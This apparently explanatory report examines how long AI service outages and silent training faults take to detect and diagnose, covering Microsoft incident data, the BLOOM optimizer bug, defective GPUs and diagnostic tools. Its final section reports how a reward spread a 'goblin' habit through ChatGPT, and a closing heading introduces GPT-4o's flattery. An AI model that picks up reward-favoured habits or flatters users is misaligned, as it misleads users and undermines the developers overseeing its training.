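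It recommended that cloud companies say early in an investigation what they know and what they do not, and promptly correct significant errors. This seems better than silence or a confident early explanation. Most of the information that helped defenders was direct observations, such as an internet address or an unusual log entry, which companies can share before they have a theory. Companies also need to make corrections because journalists may drop cautious wording, as they did with "most probable". Neither California's nor New York's reporting section would have required Microsoft to file the correction if it had given its crash-dump explanation in a report under that section.

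## Generative AI services compared with other cloud services

Generative AI incidents at Microsoft took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as incidents in its conventional cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft is well placed to compare the two because it hosts OpenAI's GPT models alongside conventional services and logs incidents in both in the same database. Generative AI products rely on the same kinds of servers, networks and settings files as other online services, so ordinary outages should be a fair guide to how long their failures take to repair, unless something about the model makes those failures harder to deal with.

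### What Microsoft compared

The study covers incidents from June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to February 2024. The researchers counted an incident as generative AI if engineers had filed it under a service such as Azure OpenAI, or if its title contained a word like "GPT" or "LLM" (large language model). They left out incidents that were still open. This gave them hundreds of thousands of AI incidents, and they collected the same number from Microsoft's other services over the same period.

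Studying causes and fixes required reading the engineers' notes, so this part of the study used a much smaller set of high-severity incidents, all with a detailed root-cause analysis. Two researchers independently labelled each incident's symptom, cause and fix. They worked out the categories on 40% of the incidents, checked them on another 20%, and measured their agreement on the rest. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.92 for symptoms, 0.93 for causes and 0.89 for fixes. These scores slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers labelled the incidents in several rounds and kept the round with the best agreement.

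| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |
| Incidents that people found before monitors did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Microsoft does not allow the researchers to publish real durations, so they give times in an undisclosed unit, and outsiders can interpret only the ratio. The two means give a ratio of 1.72, but elsewhere the paper reports 1.83. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the highest ratio the unrounded means could give is 1.74 (1.125 divided by 0.645). The higher figure may come from a slightly different set of incidents.

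Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the means cover the full samples. Davidovič's objection to average durations applies to companies with a few hundred incidents, not hundreds of thousands. Low-severity AI incidents may have inflated the mean, because engineers often left them open for a long time. But the AI services were also slower at each severity level, so low-severity incidents can't fully explain the difference.

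### Why the AI incidents took longer

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the delay to monitors, which are programs that watch a service and raise an alarm when, for example, more than 4% of calls to it fail within an hour. This works well for failed calls, but not for wrong answers that arrive on time. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, explain why a better monitor is hard to write. An engineer can test an ordinary service by sending it a fixed request and checking for the expected reply. If she asks a language model how many legs humans have and expects "two", the test could reject a correct answer from a more careful version of the model, which might add that some people have one leg or none. Even slowness is hard to define, because a model should take longer to summarise hundreds of pages than to answer a short question. In a 2024 survey they cite, half of the practitioners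 did not monitor their models' performance in production at all.

Invalid output is too rare to explain the whole gap in detection. It accounted for only 14.5% of the high-severity AI incidents: 10.7% were poor or irrelevant answers, and 3.8% were faults in the filters that block harmful content. In 49.8% the service was slow or partly failing, and in 35.7% a model or its computing resources failed to deploy. If people had found every case of invalid output, and monitors had done as well on everything else as they do in other services, people would have found about 26% of AI incidents. They actually found 38.3%. The rest of the gap probably arose because Microsoft had not yet tuned monitors it had adapted from other services, which would also explain the false alarms.

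The paper also cites reassignment as a cause, when one team has to pass an incident to another. A monitor usually names the failing service in its report's title, so the report goes to the right team. Engineers reassigned 9.3% of the incidents that monitors found and 14.3% of those that people found. At those rates, the greater share of human reports would cause only about one extra reassignment per hundred incidents, so this can't have added much time.

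A better explanation is that one symptom can have many causes. If a model starts producing gibberish, the reason may be a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug or customer error, and a different team may be responsible for each. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) illustrates this with an invented online yarn shop. Customers complain about "weird" search results for several days, and the finance department notices that revenue is down. An engineer suspects a broken model, an out-of-date model or a fault in the software that runs it. She talks to support, finance, the shop's managers and two groups of engineers, then compares 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. She finds that the model is working properly, but warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn, and the main supplier has run out of it.

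Underwood founded Google's machine-learning reliability team, so the story presumably draws on real experience, but we can't tell from it how much time this kind of search adds. Chen and colleagues don't measure that time either.

Their comparison also doesn't show whether the AI incidents took longer because the services used AI or because they were new. At the time, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and the researchers did not match them with conventional services of the same age. A new service of any kind is likely to have fewer monitors and troubleshooting guides, and its engineers have probably not seen its failures before. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner, but the AI incidents took longer with or without a guide, whether a person or a monitor had found them, and whichever type of fix the engineers used. Either the complexity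 of AI systems or the engineers' inexperience with new services could cause such a uniform delay.

### Restoring service before finding the cause

Code bugs caused 21.5% of the high-severity AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code:

| What ended the incident | Share of AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised steps, such as blocking one user | 22.4% |
| The service recovered without intervention | 19.7% |
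| Rollback of a release or setting | 15.2% |
| A change of settings | 13.0% |
| Repairing, restarting or adding infrastructure | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| A code change | 7.6% |

Even if every code change fixed a bug, about two thirds of the incidents caused by bugs ended in some other way. Engineers rolled back a release, which can also remove a bug, in 8.9% of all incidents. Even if every rollback did so, service returned in nearly a quarter of the bug-related incidents while the bug was still in the code.

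The engineers may have known exactly which line was wrong and chosen something faster than a code change, which has to be tested and released. The improvised fixes are better evidence that mitigation often comes before diagnosis. According to Chen and colleagues, engineers used them to relieve the symptoms quickly and were not always familiar with the cause. In one case, a single customer's requests were overloading a service, so the engineers limited how often that customer could send them, which they could do without knowing why the service handled the load so badly. In 42% of incidents, engineers improvised a fix or the service recovered by itself, and in many of these the cause may well have been unknown when the harm stopped.

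In Microsoft's other services, improvised fixes ended 54.7% of high-severity incidents. Its generative AI services needed about three times as many code changes and configuration updates. Engineers seem to have had fewer shortcuts for the AI failures, so they may have had to understand more of the problem before they could stop it. If so, part of the extra time to mitigate was spent on diagnosis, but the study doesn't time the two stages separately.

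Its sample also can't show how often diagnosis fails altogether, because the researchers chose only high-severity incidents that already had a detailed root cause. BakerHostetler's data on network intrusions includes unexplained cases, which made up about a third of the total.

### How many AI failures are ordinary software faults

Google has run machine-learning systems for much longer than Microsoft has hosted GPT models. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continually collects data, trains models on it and delivers the results. They concluded that most had little to do with machine learning and more often arose because the pipeline was a distributed system, with its work spread over many machines that have to coordinate.

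*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) reports that 60 of 96 failures (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. Some came from errors in the program that schedules the pipeline's work, and others from joining data from several sources incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, gives slightly different figures for the same study: 30% of the failures were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". That would be about 29 machine-learning failures, compared with 36 by Huyen's count. The other seven or so may be borderline cases, in which machine learning contributed to the failure but didn't cause it. On either count, between 60% and 70% of the failures could have happened in a system with no model.

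The same pattern appears in an O'Reilly book on machine-learning reliability that Underwood co-wrote. It lists the most common failures of training pipelines as missing or badly formatted data, bugs, wrong settings, too few resources, broken hardware and faults in distributed systems. All of these also occur in ordinary data pipelines. According to the book, the distributed-system faults often arise because engineers spread training over many machines to protect it from broken hardware.

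The causes of Microsoft's incidents look even more ordinary. Infrastructure problems accounted for 27.2% of the high-severity AI incidents, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use for 14.1% and operators' mistakes for 12.7%. In one incident, engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. The categories closest to being specific to AI are bugs in checking the data a model receives (6.7%) and bugs in content filters (2.2%), but both are still discrete bugs. For example, an upload tool accepted a customer's badly formatted training file, which then caused fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to fail.

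None of the five categories covers a model that has learned something undesirable in training. Such failures may be rare, but the database may also miss them. Microsoft mostly hosts GPT models that OpenAI trained, so OpenAI would probably be the one to investigate a learned behaviour. And if a model has given bad advice since its release, there is no change to prompt an engineer to open an incident.

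Failure counts also don't measure how much time failures take. Huyen thinks failures specific to machine learning, though less common, can be more dangerous than others because they are hard to detect and fix. Underwood seems to agree. Five years after finding that most of the pipeline's outages were ordinary, he and Murphy wrote that engineers can't easily reuse the usual methods for testing, monitoring and repairing software on machine-learning systems. If the model itself is at fault and there is no good earlier version to restore, a new one can cost millions of dollars and take months. Changing the model's standing instructions or repeating some of the fine-tuning might take days or weeks, including tests. Engineers can therefore spend much of their repair time on a few unusual failures even when most of a service's failures are ordinary.

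### Newer figures, in hours

The Microsoft study ends in February 2024, and much of its data comes from the year after OpenAI released GPT-4, when there were nearly ten times as many AI incidents as in the GPT-3.5 period. AI services have changed a lot since then, but they have not obviously become more reliable. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of complaints from American users between January 2025 and April 2026. The analysis counted the days when a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Four leading AI apps had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Anthropic's Claude. These figures partly reflect rapid growth in use, and they don't show how long each disruption lasted.

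The best update on durations also comes from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's platforms for running AI models between April and June 2025. Automated systems detected 74% of them before any customer complained. The other 26% is well below the 38.3% in the older study, but the older study covered incidents of every severity across many services, and monitors probably catch serious failures more easily. The newer study has no comparison group of conventional services, so it can't show whether AI incidents still take longer.

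The causes were again mostly ordinary. In 60% of incidents, the software that runs the models failed, usually because requests timed out or machines ran out of resources. Only about five of the 156 involved invalid output, which the researchers traced to wrong settings. Huyen expected the share of failures specific to machine learning to rise as engineers got better at preventing the ordinary ones. There is no sign of that here, though a platform that only runs finished models is less likely to have such failures than a pipeline that trains them.

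A follow-up paper on the same incidents, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, gives the hours from onset to mitigation. If the durations follow a lognormal curve, as in the earlier outage example, the median and the 75th percentile are enough to estimate how many incidents were still going on at the legal deadlines:

| Month (2025) | Median | 75th percentile | Estimated share longer than 72 hours | Estimated share longer than 15 days |
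|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours | 14% | 3% |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours | 21% | 9% |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours | 0.8% | Almost none |

The June estimate for 72 hours is the same as in the earlier example, but the May estimate is 26 times as high. With only about 50 incidents a month, a few slow ones can move the 75th percentile a long way, so a single month's figure is unreliable. The median was much steadier, at six to eight hours, which is several times the typical duration in the VOID. But Microsoft's durations end when its engineers record the incident as mitigated, which may be later than the public announcement that the VOID uses. In 75 of the 156 incidents, the engineers only confirmed that the problem had gone away, and some of the recorded time was probably spent waiting for that confirmation.

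Ranganathan and colleagues also define a separate time from detection to diagnosis, which the outage records lack. They say they analysed it, but they publish durations only for mitigation.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their public status pages by the end of August 2024. The companies first label an incident "investigating" and then "identified", so the time between the two labels shows roughly how long engineers took to find the problem. This usually took 39 minutes (0.65 hours).

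During a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, OpenAI's engineers took 2 hours 43 minutes to identify the issue. Users began reporting problems at about 17:30 UTC, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56 and identified the issue at 20:39. Engineers had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the outage over at 20:56, so identifying the issue took about 90% of the three hours from the start of the investigation. Cloudflare's engineers took about as long to trace their own outage to the feature file. OpenAI published its explanation just over a week after the outage, which would have missed a 72-hour deadline but met a 15-day one.

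The 39-minute figure may understate how long diagnosis took. A company can mark a problem as identified when it knows which component is failing, long before it knows why. Only 205 of the 542 reports carried the "identified" label, and the incidents without it may have been the hardest to diagnose. Only 33 of the reports, about 6%, included a postmortem.

Status pages also mostly cover failures that users can see. Engineers have not yet agreed on what to time when a model's output goes wrong without an error message. In August 2026 an independent engineer submitted a draft proposal, *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), to the body that sets internet standards. It names the stages of such an incident and measures them from when information about it reaches someone responsible. As with the legal deadlines, the weeks before anyone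 notices the problem would not count.

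## Training faults that raise no error

The incident records of Microsoft and OpenAI mostly cover models that are serving customers. Faults can also occur during training, when there are no customers to report them. Engineers then rely mainly on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data and should fall as training continues. Some faults damage the model while the loss looks normal.

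Training failures can take a long time to explain even after someone has noticed them. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) cites figures from one company's training platform, where failures that staff had escalated took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose, and 41.9% took more than a day. This is one of the few published measurements of diagnosis time itself. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, about one failure in nine would still be unexplained after 72 hours, and fewer than 1% after 15 days. For a silent fault, the time before anyone notices it must be added to the diagnosis time.

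### How BLOOM's weights drifted apart

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. BigScience, a research project started by Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Training took three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. BigScience ran eight copies of the model side by side on different data, and each copy filled 48 GPUs. To make a copy fit, the engineers split most of the model's layers into pieces, and each GPU in a small group stored and updated only its own piece.

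The LayerNorm layers, which keep the numbers passing through the model within a steady range, were too small to be worth splitting across GPUs. Every GPU in the group held a full copy of these layers' weights, and the copies should have stayed identical throughout training.

The GPUs' copies of the LayerNorm weights drifted apart because of a bug in the optimizer, the code that adjusts the weights after each training step. When the adjustments in a step are too large overall, the optimizer scales them all down, which engineers call gradient clipping. It should count each duplicated weight only once when measuring the overall size, but include every copy when scaling the adjustments down. The code skipped the extra copies when scaling instead of when measuring, so only the first GPU in each group scaled down its LayerNorm adjustments.

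In a simplified example, suppose a LayerNorm weight is 1.000 on every GPU and clipping should reduce its next increase from 0.004 to 0.002. If only the first GPU applies the clipping, its copy of the weight becomes 1.002 and the others become 1.004. The GPUs then start the next step from different values, and the gap can grow.

Nothing crashed, and the loss kept falling. The LayerNorm layers hold less than 1% of the weights, and each GPU kept using its own version, so the rest of the model presumably adapted to the differences. The damage appears when someone merges the pieces into one file to release the model or rearrange the GPUs, because the file holds only one version of each LayerNorm weight. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the bug in a small model in *Training with Confidence*. Merging the weights raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after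 4,000.

BLOOM's engineers noticed the drift after ten days, while investigating another error. At their usual pace of 100 steps every three hours, they had trained for about 8,000 steps by then. Without that error, they might not have noticed the drift until they tried to release the model.

Diagnosing and fixing the bug took four more days, according to Jiang and colleagues' conference slides. Their paper instead gives 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem, a figure that may include the ten days before anyone noticed it. It also gives nine days for merging the weights and limiting the damage. On any of these figures, the engineers knew the cause within 15 days of noticing the problem, but may not have known it within 72 hours.

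The team had no particular reason to suspect the optimizer while the loss looked healthy. It was an obvious suspect in hindsight because, as Hugging Face writes, the team had finished it at the last moment, under pressure to start before their time on the supercomputer ran out.

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes another silent bug that engineers found by accident. About four and a half days into Bloomberg's training of a language model for finance, the adjustments to the model's weights began to grow steadily. While looking for the cause, the engineers found a different problem. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was also acting on LayerNorm weights that start at one, which it should not have done.

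### Inferring rules from healthy runs

Jiang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a program called TrainCheck to find such bugs. It checks whether a training run obeys rules that any correct run should obey, for example that copies of a weight stay equal. Writing these rules by hand would take a lot of work, and training software changes quickly, so TrainCheck infers them from runs that people trust, such as a software library's official examples.

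TrainCheck first records which functions the healthy program calls and how its weights change. It stores a hash of each set of weights, because the weights themselves would take up far too much space. A hash is a short number that will almost certainly change if any of the weights do. TrainCheck then searches the recording for five kinds of pattern, such as two values always being equal or one function always running before another.

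Most patterns hold only in some circumstances, so TrainCheck also has to work out when each one applies. In one recording, a LayerNorm weight had the hash 411977 on two GPUs, while a weight from a split layer had the hash 650462. "Weights are equal" is true of the two LayerNorm copies but false of any pair that includes the third weight. TrainCheck looks for a property that separates the true cases from the false ones, and here it finds a label that marks whether a layer is split. The resulting rule is that the weights of an unsplit layer must be equal on every GPU in the group at the same step. If TrainCheck can't find a property that separates the cases, it discards the pattern.

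TrainCheck inferred the rule that catches the BLOOM bug from a run on two GPUs. A program that kept only the patterns that usually hold would have discarded that rule, because in the healthy run 38 pairs of weights differed for every pair that matched.

When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. Three steps of BLOOM's training took about five minutes. The alarm also provided most of the information needed for a diagnosis. The weights still matched between whole copies of the model and differed only within a group, where LayerNorm weights were the only ones that should have matched. A developer would therefore have known to check how the optimizer handled LayerNorm layers.

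The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Its alarms identified the exact cause in 10 cases and something close to it in the other 8. Programs that monitored loss and accuracy for spikes, plateaus or other anomalies detected only two of the errors, both in models that had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop early, because it does not track ordinary numbers such as the planned number of steps, and another that corrupted a saved file.

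TrainCheck's score of 18 out of 20 probably overstates how well it would do on a new project. All 20 errors already had known causes, and the researchers inferred the rules from examples they chose from the relevant software library. When they used five randomly picked tutorials instead, TrainCheck caught an average of 76% of the 18 errors, or about 14. It also raises false alarms. In one test on a model that had stopped learning, 48 of its 100 alarms were irrelevant, although the researchers dismissed them quickly. The useful ones showed that the optimizer was never updating the model, because the user had given it an outdated list of weights.

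Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and companies' accounts. Users' own code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Hardware or driver faults caused only 12%, but they can be especially hard to diagnose because the code is correct.

### GPUs that miscalculate

Silent data corruption (SDC) happens when a processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error. It is rare on any one GPU but fairly common in a large training run. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta for a run on 16,000 GPUs that work out to one case about every eight days. The paper, presented at a systems conference in July 2026, examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Thirteen had disrupted live training, and engineers found the other ten by running real training work on them as a test.

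Some of the defective GPUs crashed the program, which could mislead developers more than a silent fault. In one case, a GPU made a mistake while sorting data between parts of a model. A few lines later, the program tried to divide the data according to the wrong result and stopped with an error about mismatched sizes. The error led the developers to suspect the code, which was correct.

In other cases training continued, but the loss jumped. Bugs and unstable models can also cause this and are more common than defective GPUs, so engineers usually investigated the software first. They often spent days or weeks on this, and considered the hardware only when they had run out of other explanations.

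Testing the hardware earlier would often not have helped, because standard tests each missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The manufacturers' diagnostic tools caught 30%, a popular stress test 20%, and a research tool that searches for revealing inputs 37.5%. These tests repeat generic calculations, but many of the GPUs failed only on certain operations or on numbers within a certain range. One GPU gave wrong answers only for certain ranges of values, and its errors were smaller than a thousandth. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

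A GPU that passes its first tests can also fail later. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to wear from constant heavy use.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

ByteDance's engineers ran the same training job ten times to find the cause of a spike in the loss. Each run used the same cluster and started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The loss spiked similarly in runs 1 and 2, as it might with a bug or a bad batch of data. But runs 3 and 4 went smoothly, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, the loss spiked again, at completely different steps from before.

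Zheng and colleagues reason that a bug would normally make the program fail at the same point each time. Erratic failures are therefore good evidence of faulty hardware, but not proof, since bugs that depend on timing can also cause them. Microsoft's crash-dump explanation involved a bug of that kind. The engineers therefore stopped training and took the suspect machines offline to confirm that one of them had a defective GPU.

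The engineers were fairly lucky that the fault appeared so often, in at least six of the ten runs. If it had appeared in one run in a hundred, there would have been a 90% chance that all ten were clean, and they would probably have gone back to looking for a bug.

### Why randomness gets in the way

In ordinary training, the same calculation gives slightly different answers each time it runs, even on healthy GPUs. This makes a defective GPU much harder to find, because engineers can't identify it by comparing its answers with those of a healthy one.

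This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but thousands of them add numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the work finishes first.

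The order can also change if a network card fails and the software reroutes its messages. Repeating the job on a smaller, cheaper cluster doesn't solve the problem either, because the software then divides the work differently. In one of ByteDance's experiments, the difference in loss between 64 and 128 healthy GPUs was larger than the difference caused by a defective GPU.

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of every calculation and message. They keep the deliberate randomness in training, such as the shuffling of the data, but save the settings that generated it so that they can reproduce the same shuffle. Healthy GPUs then give identical answers down to the last digit. This is exact replay, and any difference between a replay and a healthy run points to a fault. It made each training step less than 0.01% slower at ByteDance and cut debugging time by 70%. (The 70% seems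 to cover problems of all kinds, not only defective GPUs.)

Other organisations use similar checks. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, describes a team that maintains its own version of a training library and had to merge changes from the original library 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team runs 50 training steps and compares the loss, the size of the adjustments and the memory use with those of an earlier run. If any of these differ at all, the team bisects the changes to find the reason.

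### Comparing replicas

ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, uses exact replay to find the defective GPU in two stages. A large training job already runs many copies of the model on different data. SDCHunter splits the copies in half, runs both halves on the same data from the latest checkpoint, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass from one set of GPUs to the next. A mismatch shows which groups produced different results, and if it isn't clear which group is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to find out. This stage replays fewer than 100 training steps.

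The engineers can then remove the suspect group and resume training before they know which GPU is defective. Much like a rollback, this mitigates the problem before it is diagnosed. In the second stage, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, then compares the two runs layer by layer and uses the first difference to find the defective GPU.

Checking every operation on every GPU from the start is impractical because it makes training nearly eight times slower. It can also hide the fault. When the researchers added detailed recording to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the recording changed the timing of the calculations.

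By the time of the study, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that diagnosis now takes under an hour instead of several days. That figure seems to cover only the second stage, because they write in one place that the first stage takes "hours". A complete diagnosis could therefore sometimes take most of a working day, which is still a large improvement.

They also report that SDCHunter detected every confirmed defective GPU, but any defective GPU it missed might never have been confirmed. In a fairer test, the researchers corrupted calculations on purpose, and SDCHunter detected 91% of them.

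### How many replays an intermittent fault needs

Exact replay removes the randomness of healthy GPUs, but a defective GPU can still behave erratically. The rarer the fault, the more replays engineers need to see it, as with the ticket seller's intermittent payment failures. If the fault appears in a fraction *p* of replays, the chance of missing it in all *n* replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

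The table gives the number of replays for various rates and how long they would take at an illustrative one minute each. The last column is ByteDance's estimate of the computing needed to diagnose a defective GPU with ordinary software replay, as a share of the entire training run's computing.

| Replays in which the fault appears | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at one minute each | Computing needed, as a share of the training run |
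|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | Half an hour | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 300 | 5 hours | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 2 days | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 3 weeks | 290% |

At 0.1%, engineers could just about find the fault within 72 hours if they started replaying at once. At 0.01%, they would miss a 15-day deadline, and ByteDance estimates that the search would use almost three times as much computing as training the model. Once the search is down to one GPU, more machines don't help, because the suspect GPU has to run all the replays itself.

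Even after 300 clean replays, engineers can be 95% confident only that the fault appears in less than about 1% of replays. The replays also have to use the original data, since a GPU that fails on certain numbers may never fail on others. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep the exact workload that set off the alarm.

The rates among ByteDance's defective GPUs ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%. A fault at the lowest rate would need about 300 million replays, which would take nearly 600 years at one a minute. Finishing in an hour would limit each replay to 12 microseconds, which is long enough for a small calculation but far too short for a training step. SDCHunter is meant to narrow a fault down to a single operation that engineers can repeat quickly, but it still seems unlikely to find the rarest faults within an hour unless they happen to show up early.

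### What better tools can and cannot find

Each of these faults had one specific cause. BLOOM's engineers had to correct one piece of code, and ByteDance's had to remove one GPU. Diagnosis was slow mainly because nobody was measuring anything that would have shown the fault, and tools that did measure it made diagnosis much faster. In the conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) argue that most training still relies on coarse and noisy signals. Many developers have therefore probably not adopted such tools yet.

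However, SDCHunter compares GPUs with each other, so it can't find a bug that causes the same error on all of them. TrainCheck can find some of those bugs, but it can't inspect the fast, low-level code that does much of the arithmetic, and its hashes show whether two numbers differ but not by how much.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that would probably escape both. The researchers trained a small language model on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion, but then the overall size of the adjustments to the model grew a thousandfold, and the model ended up worse than one trained with more precise arithmetic. They traced this to a rounding step: certain rows of numbers should add up to exactly zero, but rounding left a small remainder, and the resulting error grew as training went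 on. Recalculating just two layers more precisely removed almost all of the excess.

Finding this kind of fault requires an independent calculation that is known to be right. Before a long run begins, Amazon's Plumbline system runs a single training step and compares the result with that of separate code that is slower but more precise. It also fills every weight with an invalid value before loading a model, so that any weight the loading code skips is easy to see. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to check five new models on three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and traced every one to its cause.

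Plumbline's routine tests on real data run for only 100 steps, though, so they could miss a rounding error that does no visible harm until halfway through training. And if the code and GPUs work correctly but the data or rewards teach the model something undesirable, an independent calculation will give the same result.

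## Learned behaviour with no faulty line of code

In November 2025, OpenAI's staff found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" nearly three times as often as before. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward that happened to favour creature metaphors, so the models learned to produce them without any faulty line of code. An exact replay would have reproduced the habit without explaining it. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April 2026, about five months after the first count.

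### How the goblins spread

Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released that month, was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

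These numbers did not seem alarming, and OpenAI describes no further work on them until after it launched GPT-5.4 a few months later. Staff and users then noticed a bigger increase. The first useful lead came from a second analysis, which found that most of the goblins appeared for users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Its instructions told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise".

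OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the root cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

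OpenAI doesn't say when it found the cause, but it must have been between GPT-5.4's launch, which came no later than mid-March, and 29 April. Diagnosis therefore took at least a few months and at most six from the first measurement, though for much of that time nobody seems to have been looking. If GPT-5.4 came out in March, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the second search took less than two months, which is a better guide to how hard the problem was.

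Even two months may be an overestimate, because OpenAI may have known the answer for weeks before it published its explanation. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people spotted the odd instruction in Codex after GPT-5.5's release the week before, and suggests that OpenAI published the explanation because so many of them were talking about it.

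### The evidence against the Nerdy reward

The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). This narrowed the search considerably, but it didn't show that training was responsible. The mentions could also have come from the instruction to use playful language, or from users who choose a nerdy personality, who may ask more questions about fantasy games.

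The next evidence came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the compared answers came from the same task, differences in what users ask can't explain the higher scores.

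A reward with no bias toward creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but 21 is the smallest number that can give 76.2%. With 21 independent datasets, an unbiased reward would favour creatures in at least 76.2% of them only about once in 75 tries. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

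Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, which is harder to explain. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, although it had applied the reward only with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread through a feedback loop. The reward encouraged a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, and OpenAI then reused the model's answers as examples for further training. When staff searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

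The parallel rise fits this account, but it would also fit some other part of the training that encouraged creatures everywhere. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else, and it doesn't report doing so. For later models, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Those changes together should work whichever explanation is right, so a later model that didn't mention goblins wouldn't show which one is. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The diagnosis is good enough to choose a fix, though how the habit spread is less certain than where it started.

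Other researchers have begun to study this kind of spread directly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a training set that pairs ordinary questions, such as "What time is it in Perth?", with answers that all mention a goblin.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

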